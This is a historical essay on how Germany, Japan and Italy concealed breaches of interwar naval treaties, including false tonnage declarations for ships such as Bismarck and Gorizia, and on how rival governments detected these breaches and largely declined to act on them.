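- In 1924 he founded a yacht-harbour company at Travemünde, on the Baltic, which built large motor boats. One "motor yacht" was the prototype of a fast minesweeper that could also hunt submarines.
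- He lent 60,000 marks to a motor-yacht club so that it would recommend the company's boats to its members.
- He helped to found a sailing association, whose yacht school gave young men basic training as possible crews.

He also bought an aircraft factory and financed oil tankers, fishing vessels and a torpedo factory in Spain. He put money into ventures with a weaker connection to defence too, including a process for raising sunken ships by freezing them, a motor fuel made from potatoes, and a company that hoped to sell bacon to England. He reasoned that if the bacon trade grew, Germany would need fast transport ships, which would be useful in a war.

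An investment in a film company caused Lohmann's downfall. From the winter of 1923–24 he put large sums into Phoebus-Film and guaranteed its bank loans, partly without his superiors' knowledge. He wanted it to make patriotic films with no obvious political message, and to use its foreign offices as cover for intelligence agents. The investment led to the exposure of his other businesses, and the press and parliament took up the affair in the autumn of 1927. The defence minister reported on it to parliament in March 1928.

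The national audit office had no complaint about Lohmann's bookkeeping. He had taken nothing for himself, and when he died in 1930 his estate did not cover his debts. An official who investigated the affair thought he had simply taken on too many ventures to notice when one of them went wrong.

The scandal did not end the secret spending. That same autumn the navy's chief, Admiral Hans Zenker, ordered work to begin on the submarine in Spain. Nobody had exposed Mentor Bilanz, but the navy closed it as a precaution and moved its work to Igewit. From 1928 the money came from a secret special budget. According to Scherff, the navy hid its rearmament from both the government and parliament until the Lohmann case. Afterwards it had the government's "tacit approval" but still hid the work from parliament.

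Hidden funding for the naval air section grew from about 200,000 marks in 1924 to 7.3 million a year by 1933. In 1924 the section drew the money from an open budget item for "trials and instruction", using disguised invoices that airlines issued for government flights. By 1933 its funding was part of the secret budget. Schuessler recorded that after Hitler took power, the navy added money from job-creation programmes and dispensed with the body that had inspected its secret spending, leaving the audit office as the only check.

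### Excuses written in advance

On 9 September 1933 the German navy drew up a list of its breaches of Versailles, which became exhibit C-32 at Nuremberg. It had 30 entries on weapons and equipment and 14 on organisation, as a prosecutor told the International Military Tribunal. A column of remarks suggested what to say if anyone raised the matter. The prosecutor read out some of the International Military Tribunal's translation:

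| Entry | Breach | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Keeping North Sea guns in the Baltic area | They needed an overhaul, and repairs were cheaper there |
| 7 | Coastal guns of too large a calibre | There were fewer of them |
| 8 | Guns on minesweepers | They were there temporarily, for training, and every navy armed its minesweepers |
| 13 | Too many machine guns and other small arms | "Can be made light of" |
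| 18 | Building submarine parts | "Difficult to detect. If necessary can be denied" |
| 20 | Guns on fishing vessels | "For warning shots. Make little of it" |

Most of these answers admitted the fact but disputed its importance, which made sense for things a visitor could see, such as a gun on a minesweeper. In the entries read out in court, the navy suggested denying only the submarine parts, which it thought outsiders would struggle to find.

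The prosecutor guessed the list was a guide for negotiators at the international disarmament conference. Raeder broadly confirmed this in May 1946, in testimony published by Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project. He said the navy's representative there needed explanations in case the breaches came up, but insisted the breaches were small and defensive. The Allies allowed Germany 1,565 naval mines and it had 3,675, for instance, but he said these could have blocked only 27 sea miles in the Baltic.

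Raeder had a point about many entries on the navy's list of breaches, since a few guns spaced further apart along a coast did not threaten anyone. His explanation of the submarine parts was weaker. His lawyer suggested that the treaty banned only complete submarines, but the navy itself had put the parts on the list. Raeder added that Hitler wanted nothing to disturb the coming naval talks with Britain. That would explain the secrecy, but it would not make the work legal. Britain and Germany did not reach their agreement until 21 months after the date of the list.

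### Ships designed for conversion

A ship could also comply with a treaty when it entered service and still be ready for quick conversion. In 1932 the German navy wanted torpedo boats that would not count towards its limit. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, Raeder testified that he had torpedo tubes fitted to one boat at a time, tested and then removed. The navy kept the tubes for all the boats in store, ready to fit, so an inspector would have found at most one armed boat.

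Japan used the same idea on a much larger scale with its Mogami-class cruisers. It already had all twelve of the cruisers with 8-inch guns that the 1930 London treaty allowed, so the Mogamis carried 6.1-inch guns, in five turrets of three. But the designers made the turret mountings large enough to take turrets with two 8-inch guns each.

The limits expired at the end of 1936, and from 1939 Japanese dockyards replaced the five triple 6.1-inch turrets on each of the four ships with 8-inch ones. This gave Japan four more 8-inch cruisers without building new hulls. Each cruiser now had ten guns instead of fifteen, but an 8-inch shell weighed about 126 kilograms and a 6.1-inch shell about 56, so the weight of a full broadside rose by half, from roughly 840 kilograms to 1,260.

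Japan had declared a false displacement for these ships, but they did carry 6.1-inch guns while the treaty was in force. A foreign officer could have counted and measured every gun and found nothing wrong. The evidence of Japan's intention was in the dimensions of the turret mountings, which the treaties did not require anyone to report.

Aircraft carriers were another category with a tight limit. The 1930 treaty left naval auxiliaries such as tankers and supply ships out of the tonnage totals if they were slow, lightly armed and not equipped for aircraft to land on. In the 1920s, Lohmann had hoped that his German tankers could also serve as aircraft carriers in wartime. Japan designed several auxiliaries with hulls and machinery suited to use as carriers.

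One of them, Takasaki, began as a fast tanker and was redesigned as a submarine tender, a supply and repair ship for submarines, but it never served as either. After the treaties lapsed, the navy spent most of 1940 giving it a flight deck and a hangar, and it entered service that December as the carrier Zuihō. The navy converted four more tenders during the war: Tsurugizaki, Taigei, Chitose and Chiyoda. The five ships carried about 30 aircraft each. Some conversions took most of a year, so this reserve was slower to use than a store of torpedo tubes, but converting a tender was still much faster than building a new carrier.

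### Yamato

Japan concealed the battleship Yamato more thoroughly than any of these ships, but building it did not break a naval treaty. The navy began the design in 1934, when the treaties still bound Japan, but they limited construction, not design. It laid the keel at Kure on 4 November 1937, ten months after the old limits expired. Japan had refused to sign the 1936 treaty, so it was free to build a ship of more than 60,000 tons without telling anyone.

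Secrecy was still valuable, because rivals who knew the ship's size and guns could have designed a ship to match it. At Kure the navy fenced the building dock and partly roofed it. The sister ship, Musashi, was harder to hide because Mitsubishi built it on a slipway overlooked by the town of Nagasaki. The shipyard hung curtains of sisal rope around the hull, and bought so much rope that fishermen ran short.

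In the shipyards, the navy let most workers see only the drawings for their own part of the ship. It also disguised the cost by asking parliament to fund destroyers that the navy did not intend to build, and putting that money towards the battleships.

Yamato's main guns had a calibre of 46 centimetres, or 18.1 inches, the largest on any battleship, but the navy officially called them 40-centimetre guns. The label was believable because the older battleship Nagato already carried guns that Japan described the same way. Anyone who saw it in a document would have expected a shell of about 1,020 kilograms, whereas Yamato's armour-piercing shell weighed 1,460 kilograms.

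## How and when were the false declarations found out?

In the best documented cases, foreign governments took about five to ten years to establish that a warship was heavier than its owner admitted. Their naval staffs suspected it much sooner, sometimes within months, but could rarely examine the ship or its drawings closely enough to be sure.

| How it came out | Case | Breach began | Outsiders' knowledge | Delay |
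|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officers doubted the declaration | Bismarck | July 1936 | Early 1937 (suspicion only) | About 6 months |
| A diplomat noticed the ship's draught | Bismarck | July 1936 | 1939 (suspicion only) | About 3 years |
| Press investigation | German navy's secret funds | Winter 1923–24 | Autumn 1927 | About 3½ years |
| Accident | Gorizia | December 1931 | August–September 1936 | 4 years 8 months |
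| Wartime intelligence | Tirpitz, Bismarck's sister ship | October 1936 | By August 1942 | Under 6 years |
| Captured archives | Bismarck | July 1936 | November 1945 (public) | 9 years 4 months |
| Captured archives | Scharnhorst | November 1935 | November 1945 (public) | 10 years |

Codebreaking is missing from the table because its known successes were of another kind.

### Gorizia in dry dock

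The Italian Zara-class cruiser Gorizia entered service on 31 December 1931. Italy officially rated it at 10,000 tons, but its real standard displacement was 11,712 tons. In the summer of 1936 it attended a German naval review at Kiel. The British cruiser Neptune was also there, so British officers had a good look at Gorizia, apparently without noticing anything wrong.

Gorizia called at Tangier on 24 August. On the night it sailed for Italy, its forward tank of aircraft fuel exploded and seriously damaged the ship. The crew returned to Tangier and then, on 25 August, took the ship to the British base at Gibraltar for temporary repairs. British officials examined it there in dry dock and concluded that it exceeded 10,000 tons, but Britain made no formal complaint.

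The officers at Kiel could not have reached the same conclusion just by looking. Draught marks show how deep a ship is sitting, but a warship's fuel can weigh more than the tonnage its owner is hiding. Fully loaded, Gorizia displaced 14,330 tons, which was 2,618 more than its standard displacement, and the difference was essentially fuel and boiler water. The illegal excess was 1,712 tons. With empty tanks, Gorizia would therefore have floated at about the same level as a lawful cruiser of the same shape carrying two-thirds of its fuel.

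A dry dock removes most of this uncertainty. Dockyard staff can read the draught marks as the ship floats in, then pump out the water and measure the hull below the waterline. The volume of that part of the hull gives the ship's weight. The staff also need to know what is in the tanks, because an unevenly loaded ship can slip off the blocks that support it. The Italians would have found it hard to refuse to discuss fuel after an explosion in one of those tanks.

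The discovery depended on luck, because Gorizia would probably have gone to an Italian yard if the tank had exploded a day's sailing further east. It came only four months before the Washington treaty expired, when Italy had been operating the class for nearly five years.

Accidents also exposed Japan's overloaded ships, but only to the Japanese. Tomozuru and the ships damaged by the 1935 typhoon went to Japanese dockyards, and the navy kept the results secret.

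### What Germany told the Admiralty

In November 1935, Germany's naval attaché in London, Captain Erwin Wassner, began giving Britain the particulars of new German ships, well over a year before the 1937 agreement set out a detailed written duty to do so. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025) reports that Germany declared a standard displacement of 26,000 tons, a waterline length of 226 metres and a beam of 30 metres for those two ships. Their real displacement was 31,300 tons.

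The German navy had already abandoned a much bigger deception about the same ships. In June 1934 they were still officially 10,000-ton vessels, and Hitler did not want foreigners to know that the navy planned to enlarge them. At Nuremberg, Admiral Raeder's lawyer asked him whether any foreign expert who sighted such a ship would see that 10,000 tons had become 26,000. "Yes, of course," Raeder replied, according to the Battleship Bismarck Website's transcript, *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*. A navy could reasonably hope to hide an extra 5,000 tons, but not 16,000 once the ship went to sea.

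Germany reported Bismarck's details in July 1936. According to an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare, the declared figures were 35,000 tons, a beam of 118 feet and a draught of 26 feet. The Admiralty's Director of Naval Construction, its chief ship designer, thought such a broad, shallow ship was meant mainly to fight the Soviet navy in the Baltic, and some senior officers agreed.

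This was a sensible reading of the hull, and partly right. The beam was real, and Raeder testified that the designers had made Germany's new battleships broad to keep them shallow, because deep ships could not always navigate the mouths of the Elbe, Weser and Jade. But the ship had to cross that shallow water to leave port, wherever it was meant to fight, so the British could not infer from the design where that would be. The director had less cause to doubt the figure for the draught once he had found a reason for it to be shallow.

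By early 1937 some officers in the Naval Intelligence Division disagreed. They argued that the Germans were probably lying and that the ship was heavier and deeper in the water than declared, which suggested it was meant for long-range raiding in the open ocean. They were right about both the weight and the draught but had no measurement to prove it. Weapons and Warfare attributes the Admiralty's acceptance of the figure largely to the politics of appeasement and to the fear that a closer look would oblige Britain to build bigger ships too. That may be correct, but the account is not always careful. It says standard displacement excluded ammunition, which the treaties counted.

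Captain Troubridge, Britain's naval attaché in Berlin, also warned in late December 1936 that the naval agreement would go the way of Germany's other agreements when the time was ripe, "but the time is not yet". The Foreign Office never received that warning, possibly because the ambassador thought an attaché should keep to naval matters. Troubridge was predicting that Germany would abandon the agreement, not claiming that it was already cheating. He said after the war that he had been wary but had hoped the Germans would keep to the limits.

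The best peacetime evidence came from Hamburg, where Blohm & Voss was building Bismarck. Some time after the ship's launch in February 1939, a British diplomat there judged that it was "drawing a good deal more than she should". If he saw the ship while it was still fitting out, that makes the evidence stronger, because a ship without many of its guns, stores and fittings should draw less than its declared standard draught.

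Ministers continued to pass on the German figures or to vouch for the exchange that produced them. Hansard (1939) records that in May 1939, about two weeks after Hitler denounced the naval agreement, an MP asked whether Britain had received particulars of all the latest German ships. The Admiralty's spokesman answered, "That is so." His answer was true, since Germany had sent the particulars, but nobody had asked whether they were correct.

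### The constructor's check

The Director of Naval Construction could put the German figures through the formula length × beam × draught × C ÷ 35, in which constructors call C the *block coefficient*. With Bismarck's notified dimensions in feet, a box that the hull filled completely would displace

790.7 × 118.1 × 25.9 ÷ 35 ≈ 69,100 tons.

Dividing the declared 35,000 tons by this gives a C of about 0.51, against about 0.55 for the real ship.

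The test therefore depended on whether a constructor would believe a C of 0.51. That was low for a battleship but not absurd, since a fast ship needs fine ends. For a box of this size, each hundredth in C adds nearly 700 tons, so a constructor who was unsure of C by four hundredths could not tell a 35,000-ton ship from one of almost 38,000 tons.

Comparing several declarations might have helped more. Two companion posts on the same blog, *Characteristics of German heavy cruisers Blücher and Admiral Hipper* and *Characteristics of German pocket battleship Admiral Graf Spee*, give the dimensions that Germany sent to London for other ships. The formula then yields a C for each:

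| Ship | Declared tonnage | Length × beam × draught (metres) | Implied C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral Graf Spee | 10,000 | 181.7 × 21.66 × 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Admiral Hipper | 10,000 | 195.0 × 21.3 × 4.7 | 0.51 |
| Scharnhorst | 26,000 | 226.0 × 30.0 × 7.5 | 0.51 |
| Bismarck | 35,000 | 241.0 × 36.0 × 7.9 | 0.51 |

These ships differed greatly in size and purpose, yet their declared figures imply hulls of equal fineness to within about a hundredth. An analyst who compared the figures might have wondered whether someone in Berlin was calculating the draughts from the tonnages. But the similarity could also be a coincidence, because fast warships of the time did not vary much in fineness.

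The formula has another weakness, which is that it treats a foot of draught near the keel as if it held as much hull as a foot near the waterline. Hulls widen as they rise, so the top foot holds more. The loading figures on NavWeaps allow a better estimate for Bismarck. Between standard and design load the ship gained 3,529 tons and sank 1.97 feet deeper, which is about 1,790 tons per foot. Germany had understated the draught by 2.6 feet. At the false draught the real hull would have displaced

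41,700 − (2.6 × 1,790) ≈ 37,000 tons.

By this estimate, the false draught hid about 4,700 of the 6,700 excess tons, rather more than the simple formula suggests. Someone who knew the exact shape of the hull could still have detected the other 2,000 tons. To hide those too, Germany would have had to report a draught of about 24 feet 9 inches, over a foot shallower than the one it declared.

Germany had little reason to falsify the length or the beam, because foreigners could estimate both from outside. American naval intelligence collected photographs of Bismarck's construction, which the Naval Historical Center has since published. The draught was much safer to falsify, because it changes with the amount of oil aboard and can't be seen in a photograph of a hull on a slipway.

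### Codebreakers and newspapers

British codebreakers worked far faster than the officers trying to assess German ships. Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930* describes a file of 397 messages that the codebreakers intercepted and deciphered during the conference. A Japanese telegram of 14 March was ready in English five days later, though one of 8 February took five weeks. The codebreakers read almost all of Japan's traffic and parts of America's. They had less success with France and Italy, whose delegations sent many of their most important messages by diplomatic bag.

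The two telegrams that Webster prints were about bargaining. In one, Tokyo told its delegates to stand firm on a fleet 70 per cent as large as America's. In the other, the delegates warned that they would struggle to get more concessions and should not let Japan take the blame if the talks broke down. Both were very useful to British negotiators, but neither revealed how much Japan's cruisers weighed. The four Myōkōs were 16 per cent over the limit at the time. The delegation in London had no reason to discuss the excess by telegram and may not have known about it. Codebreakers could read only what a government transmitted, and a ship's real weight could stay in the files of the office that designed it.

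In 1927 the German press and parliament took up Captain Lohmann's investment in the film company Phoebus, and so exposed the navy's secret funds. They could trace the investment through bank loans and an ordinary company. Journalists did less well on tonnage, where they mostly repeated the official figures. In November 1937 Hector Bywater, a well-known British naval correspondent, listed Germany's new ships in the Daily Telegraph. According to the summary in the United Press Association's *German Navy*, his list included two battleships of 35,000 tons and two of 26,000. He had taken the list from a German naval yearbook, so his readers got the declared tonnages.

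The British government also used German publications. In December 1936 the First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Samuel Hoare, told Parliament that he had official information about two German battleships of 26,000 tons. For the 35,000-ton ship he cited reports in an unofficial German publication (Hansard (1936)), although according to Weapons and Warfare, Germany had notified Britain of that ship in July. He may have been protecting a confidential notification. Either way, he gave Parliament the same false number that the Admiralty had.

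About 50,000 people watched the launch of Bismarck on 14 February 1939. Hitler told them the ship was the first giant of a squadron of "35,000-tonners", according to *New Battleship*, a newspaper report of the ceremony.

### After the sinking

After the British navy sank Bismarck in May 1941, people gossiped about the ship's size. *Bismarck's Tonnage*, a New Zealand newspaper article from that September, traced the rumours to a British officer who had taken part in the chase and thought the ship "looked to be" about 50,000 tons. The article was sceptical, and reasonably so, because nobody can judge a ship's weight precisely from its appearance at sea.

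The officer's guess was nonetheless very good, since Bismarck displaced about 49,000 to 50,000 tons fully loaded. But the declared 35,000 tons excluded fuel, so anyone who compared the rumour with the official figure would have thought Germany had understated the ship's weight by 15,000 tons, much more than it actually had.

American intelligence had a nearly correct figure by the following summer. *Tirpitz* (1942), a Division of Naval Intelligence identification sheet dated August, puts Bismarck's sister ship at 41,500 tons standard, within about half a per cent of the German navy's internal figure, and gives the correct waterline length and beam. It cites no source. British ships had rescued more than 100 of Bismarck's crew, so prisoners are an obvious possibility, but agents, captured papers or analysis of the old declaration could also have contributed. The Allies had corrected this figure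 without needing the German archives, which casts doubt on the claim in Weapons and Warfare that people believed until after the war that the German battleships were about as heavy as the British ones.

Other declared figures stayed in use longer. A month later the same office issued a sheet on the pocket battleship Admiral Scheer (Division of Naval Intelligence's *Admiral Scheer* (1942)). It lists 10,000 tons standard, a waterline length of 596 feet 2 inches, a beam of 71 feet 1 inch and a mean draught of 16 feet 5 inches. Converted to metres, these dimensions are within a centimetre or two of those Germany had declared in January 1936 for Scheer's sister ship Graf Spee. Nine months into the war with Germany, the American navy had replaced the peacetime German data for one ship but was still using them for another.

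### The German navy's own table

The Admiralty obtained most of the German navy's significant records when Germany surrendered, according to *Allied and Enemy War Plans and Dispositions*, a chapter of Britain's official history of the naval war. The captured papers included a file of notes on the navy's reconstruction between 1927 and 1940. Extracts from the file became exhibit C-23 at Nuremberg, and a prosecutor read from them in open court on 27 November 1945, according to the International Military Tribunal's record of the session.

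One extract, dated 18 February 1938, compares the actual and notified displacement and draught of each class of battleship. It gives only one figure each for length and beam, which supports the idea that Germany reported those truthfully. The English translation is in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*.

The last column below gives an estimate of what each real hull would have displaced at its false draught. The estimates use the same method as for Bismarck above and assume that the other hulls had a similar shape at the waterline.

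| Ship | Actual tonnage | Notified tonnage | Actual draught (m) | Notified draught (m) | Real hull at notified draught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharnhorst | 31,300 | 26,000 | 8.55 | 7.50 | about 26,500 |
| Bismarck ("F") | 41,700 | 35,000 | 8.69 | 7.90 | about 37,100 |
| "H", option I | 56,200 | 46,850 | 9.60 | 8.40 | about 47,800 |
| "H", option II | 56,200 | 45,000 | 9.60 | 8.15 | about 46,000 |
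| "H", option III | 56,200 | 43,000 | 9.60 | 7.85 | about 43,900 |

For Scharnhorst and all three versions of "H", the false draught and the false tonnage agree to within about 2 per cent. The navy seems to have chosen a tonnage and then calculated how deep the real hull would sit at that weight. Even a foreign constructor who knew the exact shape of Scharnhorst's hull would have found almost nothing wrong with its declaration. Bismarck's declaration was the least consistent of the set, with a gap of about 6 per cent.

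The navy had not yet laid the first keel of "H", its next class of battleship, when the officials were comparing three false weights for it. The 46,850 tons in option I understated the real weight by almost exactly the same proportion as Scharnhorst's declaration had. One staff section also advised against notifying a larger tonnage than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan would probably soon publish, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race. It apparently wanted to base the declaration on rivals' expected announcements.

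Raeder did not dispute the breach when he testified in May 1946. He said the navy had not originally intended to make the ships 20 per cent larger. Because it had so few battleships, it wanted each to be as hard to sink as possible, and the extra internal walls added weight and draught. He also blamed designers who had built no heavy warships for years. Some growth of this kind is plausible and happened in other navies, but it cannot explain why officials were choosing a false figure for "H" before construction began. A navy that discovers its ship has grown can also report the new weight. The tribunal treated the displacement figures as falsified in its judgment, which is quoted on the history site PHDN.

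The numbers support one of Raeder's claims, that Germany had not exceeded its total tonnage before the war. His lawyer cited an allowance of 183,750 tons for battleships. At their true weights, Scharnhorst, Gneisenau, Bismarck and Tirpitz came to 146,000 tons, and the three pocket battleships, at their declared 10,000 tons each, bring the total to 176,000. Germany had still broken the limit on the size of each ship and its promise to report accurately.

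### False alarms

Governments also suspected breaches that probably never happened. American officers had long suspected Japan of fortifying the Pacific islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate, which the Washington treaty prohibited. Burns and Urquidi's study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found no support for this in Japanese records. Japan destroyed many military papers when it surrendered in 1945, so the lack of evidence in its archives is weaker evidence of compliance than an admission in Germany's archives is of cheating. Still, the Americans had no good evidence of fortification at the time either.

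Even so, Burns and Urquidi thought the suspicion had helped persuade American officials that Japan would not honour any treaty. They linked this to how quickly the United States abandoned the rules limiting submarine attacks on merchant ships, which it did on its first day of war with Japan.

France made a different mistake about Germany. The breaches were real, but French intelligence consistently overestimated their number and quality. This does not seem to have been for lack of information, since the same study found that Allied inspectors and military attachés had reported the extent of the violations with "remarkable accuracy". French officials already thought Germany untrustworthy, and each confirmed breach made the next rumour easier to believe. Until 1935 this made them less willing to discuss revising the Treaty of Versailles.

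The evidence on German submarines is less clear. At Nuremberg the prosecution cited a German naval historian, Admiral Assmann, to show that Germany had ignored the limits in its 1935 agreement with Britain. In the cross-examination published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, Raeder called this "perfectly wrong" and said Germany still had fewer submarines in 1938 than the agreement allowed. Burns and Urquidi also thought the evidence did not support the charge.

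In the same passage, they wrongly rejected the charge about oversized battleships. The German navy's own table had been public since November 1945, and Raeder had admitted the breach in court in 1946, 22 years before they wrote.

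## Why did discovery so seldom lead to action?

Governments that caught another navy cheating usually did nothing, because every remedy had drawbacks and none would make the offending ship lighter. Britain kept quiet about the Italian cruiser Gorizia, and it extended its agreement with Germany although some of its officers doubted the German figures. The victors of 1918 had inspectors in Germany but eventually preferred better relations to full compliance. The firmest response to a warship's size came in 1938, against Japan, which had left the treaties and made no declaration.

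### Four costly remedies

The naval treaties set no penalties. A government that discovered a breach had four main options:

| Remedy | What it allowed | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic complaint | Demanding an explanation | A quarrel, and the other side learned what its rival knew |
| Conference (1922 treaty) | Summoning the other parties to reconsider the treaty | Any change needed the offender's consent |
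| Escalation (1930 and 1936 treaties) | Exceeding certain limits after notice | Money, and probably larger fleets elsewhere |
| Withdrawal (1922 treaty) | Freedom from the limits after two years' notice | The treaty ended for everyone, including the offender |

A power could call a conference if it thought a "change of circumstances" had materially affected its national security. The others had to attend, but amending the treaty required mutual agreement. Italy could therefore have blocked any amendment meant to punish it.

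A government could escalate without anyone's consent, but a threat to build more ships worked only if other governments believed it. Burns and Urquidi, in their study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, point out that the American fleet was below its treaty strength for years and that voters strongly opposed rearmament. When Japan demanded equality in 1935, Washington could not plausibly threaten it with a building race.

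### The protest Britain did not make

British officials established in late summer 1936 that Gorizia was over 10,000 tons. The circumstances suggest several reasons why their government stayed silent, but don't prove what ministers were thinking.

Britain wanted to repair its bad relations with Italy. The League of Nations had just lifted the sanctions it had imposed, with British support, after Italy invaded Ethiopia. The Spanish Civil War had begun in July, and Britain was trying to hold Italy to a promise not to intervene. In January 1937 the two governments signed a "Gentlemen's Agreement" about the Mediterranean. A public accusation of cheating would have made all of this harder.

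Britain also had a naval reason not to protest. It wanted Italy to sign the London treaty of March 1936, which had much stricter reporting rules than the Washington treaty and applied them to cruisers. A protest would have put Italy's signature at some risk to defend a Washington limit that had only four months left to run.

A protest would have achieved little in any case. The four Zaras were already built, and together they exceeded the limit by less than 7,000 tons. Italy could not have removed the excess without rebuilding them, and it could have disputed the calculation because the treaty left several of the weights open to argument.

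Britain had already used a remedy that required no accusation. On 15 July, six weeks before Gorizia reached Gibraltar, it invoked the escalator clause of the 1930 treaty, which covered building by any power outside Part III. Time, the American news magazine, attributed this to Hitler's new navy, but Italy was outside Part III as well. As the title of the U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage by the United States, the United Kingdom* indicates, in practice navies kept ships they would otherwise have had to scrap. Japan and the United States kept extra tonnage too, so even this mild remedy enlarged other fleets.

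### Keeping the agreement with Germany

Britain had more to lose by challenging Germany. It only suspected that Germany had understated Bismarck's size, and an accusation might have led Germany to abandon the 1935 agreement, which limited its battleships to a total of 183,750 tons. Germany understated the combined tonnage of Scharnhorst, Gneisenau, Bismarck and Tirpitz by about 24,000 tons, or 13 per cent of that allowance. Even a minister who knew the true figures might have preferred a limit that Germany was partly evading to no limit at all.

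The agreement also gave Britain information. Burns and Urquidi found that civilians usually led their governments into arms control, but here the Admiralty took the initiative, hoping to prevent a race in ship numbers and to learn what Germany was building. This made it awkward to complain that Germany's reports were false, because Germany might have stopped providing them. The reports were still useful, since the lengths and beams they gave were apparently true.

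But the limit may have been worth less than it looked. Germany started so far behind that, by Burns and Urquidi's estimate, it would have needed many years to exceed 35 per cent of British strength even without an agreement. Hitler gave up little in 1935, and he denounced the agreement in April 1939, before it had seriously constrained him.

Historians disagree about whether Britain should have signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, treat it as part of a pattern of appeasement. In April 1935 Britain, France and Italy had promised at Stresa to oppose any further German effort to change the Treaty of Versailles. Two months later Britain alone agreed to let Germany have submarines. Burns and Urquidi call the agreement "a salvage operation", because Hitler had already renounced the Versailles limits and Britain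 was saving what it could.

Britain confirmed the arrangement three years later. On 30 June 1938, the First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that Britain and Germany had signed a protocol raising the battleship limit to 45,000 tons (Hansard, 1938). He said Britain did not intend to exceed 40,000 tons for the time being and trusted that other European navies would do the same. Bismarck, then under construction, was already going to exceed 40,000 tons. When an MP asked how Germany could be included, given the Treaty of Versailles, Cooper replied that Britain had had a naval treaty with Germany "for some years".

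### Inspectors who could not compel

The Allied control commissions in Germany had the right to go anywhere and demand any document. But they had too few inspectors, and the Allies had agreed to work through a German liaison committee. According to Koch and colleagues, the committee's first head was a Prussian general strongly opposed to the treaty. The committee's officers blocked or delayed visits, often citing safety, and sites nearly always got warning of a "surprise" inspection.

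Even when inspectors found a breach, they could not order anyone to correct it. The dispute went through several stages:

1. The commission objected to the German government.
2. If that failed, it complained to the Conference of Ambassadors, a body of Allied diplomats who supervised the peace settlement.
3. The ambassadors negotiated with Germany.
4. If Germany still refused, they could recommend that their governments occupy its frontier provinces until it complied.

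The Allies had few options between sending a diplomatic note and sending an army. Britain in particular thought occupation too drastic for most breaches, so the Allies increasingly ignored that option.

The threat of occupation worked while Germany believed it. At the Spa conference in the summer of 1920, the Allies gave Germany new deadlines for cutting its army and threatened occupation if it missed them. Germany quickly met most of their demands. In 1921 Britain and France threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over disarmament and war reparations. A new German government accepted their terms.

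Actually occupying the Ruhr had worse results. France and Belgium sent troops there in January 1923 after Germany fell behind on reparations, and Germany then refused to admit their inspectors for most of the year. Some of the emergency money that the German government released during the crisis went into Captain Lohmann's secret naval funds, which helped pay for new treaty breaches.

Britain and France disagreed about how strictly to enforce Germany's disarmament. France feared another invasion and at first insisted on every clause. Britain worried more about communism and an over-powerful France, and wanted the inspections to end quickly. In December 1924 the control commission reported that Germany had rebuilt its banned General Staff, kept too much equipment, and failed to reorganise its police or finish converting its arms factories to civilian use. Germany responded by offering a security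 treaty, which became the Locarno Pact of October 1925. Allied troops left the northern Rhineland in January 1926, and the commissions closed a year later with most disputes unresolved.

More evidence would probably not have led to action. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described his country's evasions in a long speech to parliament. The Allies already knew nearly everything he revealed, apart from Germany's secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union, and they continued their withdrawal. The League of Nations then became responsible for investigating breaches and, according to Koch and colleagues, "did precisely nothing".

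Koch and colleagues explain the inaction mainly by a difference in how much each side cared. Germany wanted to recover its place as a great power, while its former enemies were tired of enforcing the treaty. Koch and colleagues found the same imbalance in Iraq and North Korea decades later. In the one success among their four cases, the United States spent more than six years demanding that the Soviet Union dismantle an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. America's allies doubted that the radar mattered much, but the treaty it broke had only two parties, so the United States did not need their support. A change of Soviet leader also helped.

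### How Japan's silence became grounds for action

Japan had refused to join the 1936 treaty, so it had no obligation to make a declaration. Britain nevertheless sought a "semi-official" assurance in December 1936 that Japan had no plans for guns larger than 14 inches, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. By February 1938 there were persistent reports of much bigger Japanese battleships, and Hansard (1938) records an MP asking about ships of 43,000 tons.

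On 5 February the British, French and American ambassadors in Tokyo delivered notes asking for information and for assurances that Japan would stay within the treaty limits. Japan declined a week later. In its reply, quoted in the newspaper report *DETAILS REFUSED*, it made the fair logical point that withholding information did not mean it was planning ships outside the limits. Japan had also long argued that a treaty should limit the total size of fleets, not just the size of each ship.

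The reply left the treaty powers with a legal problem. Article 25 of the 1936 treaty allowed them to exceed its limits if an outside state authorised, built or acquired a ship that did not conform to them. They suspected that Japan had done so but could not prove it. On 8 March the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, told his embassy in London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). He preferred to rely on Article 26, which concerned national security, because Japan's refusal to give information clearly affected American security.

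The British wanted to use Article 25, and Hull soon gave way, but he suggested wording that did not require the missing proof. His draft, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, gave Japan's refusal as the reason for acting and stated that it left the treaty powers no alternative but to accept the reports. The British note that followed used the same argument. As the Wairarapa Times-Age's *NAVAL FORCE* (1938) quotes it, Japan had refused to say that the reports were "ill-founded", so Britain had to regard them as "substantially correct".

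The governments had thus asked a question, received no answer, and treated the worst plausible answer as true. They did not have to prove a breach, and legally there was none, because Japan was free to build whatever it liked. They also did not need Japan's consent, because they were claiming only the right to build larger ships of their own.

France did not join them in invoking the clause. According to an American telegram, *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, the French representative told a meeting in London around the start of March that France had not been able to confirm the Japanese building and feared "grave consequences" if the treaty broke down. On 1 April, according to the newspaper report *NAVY STRENGTH*, France announced that it would not build ships over 35,000 tons unless another European power did. Germany and Italy were already building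 such ships, and their false declarations helped to hide that France's condition had been met.

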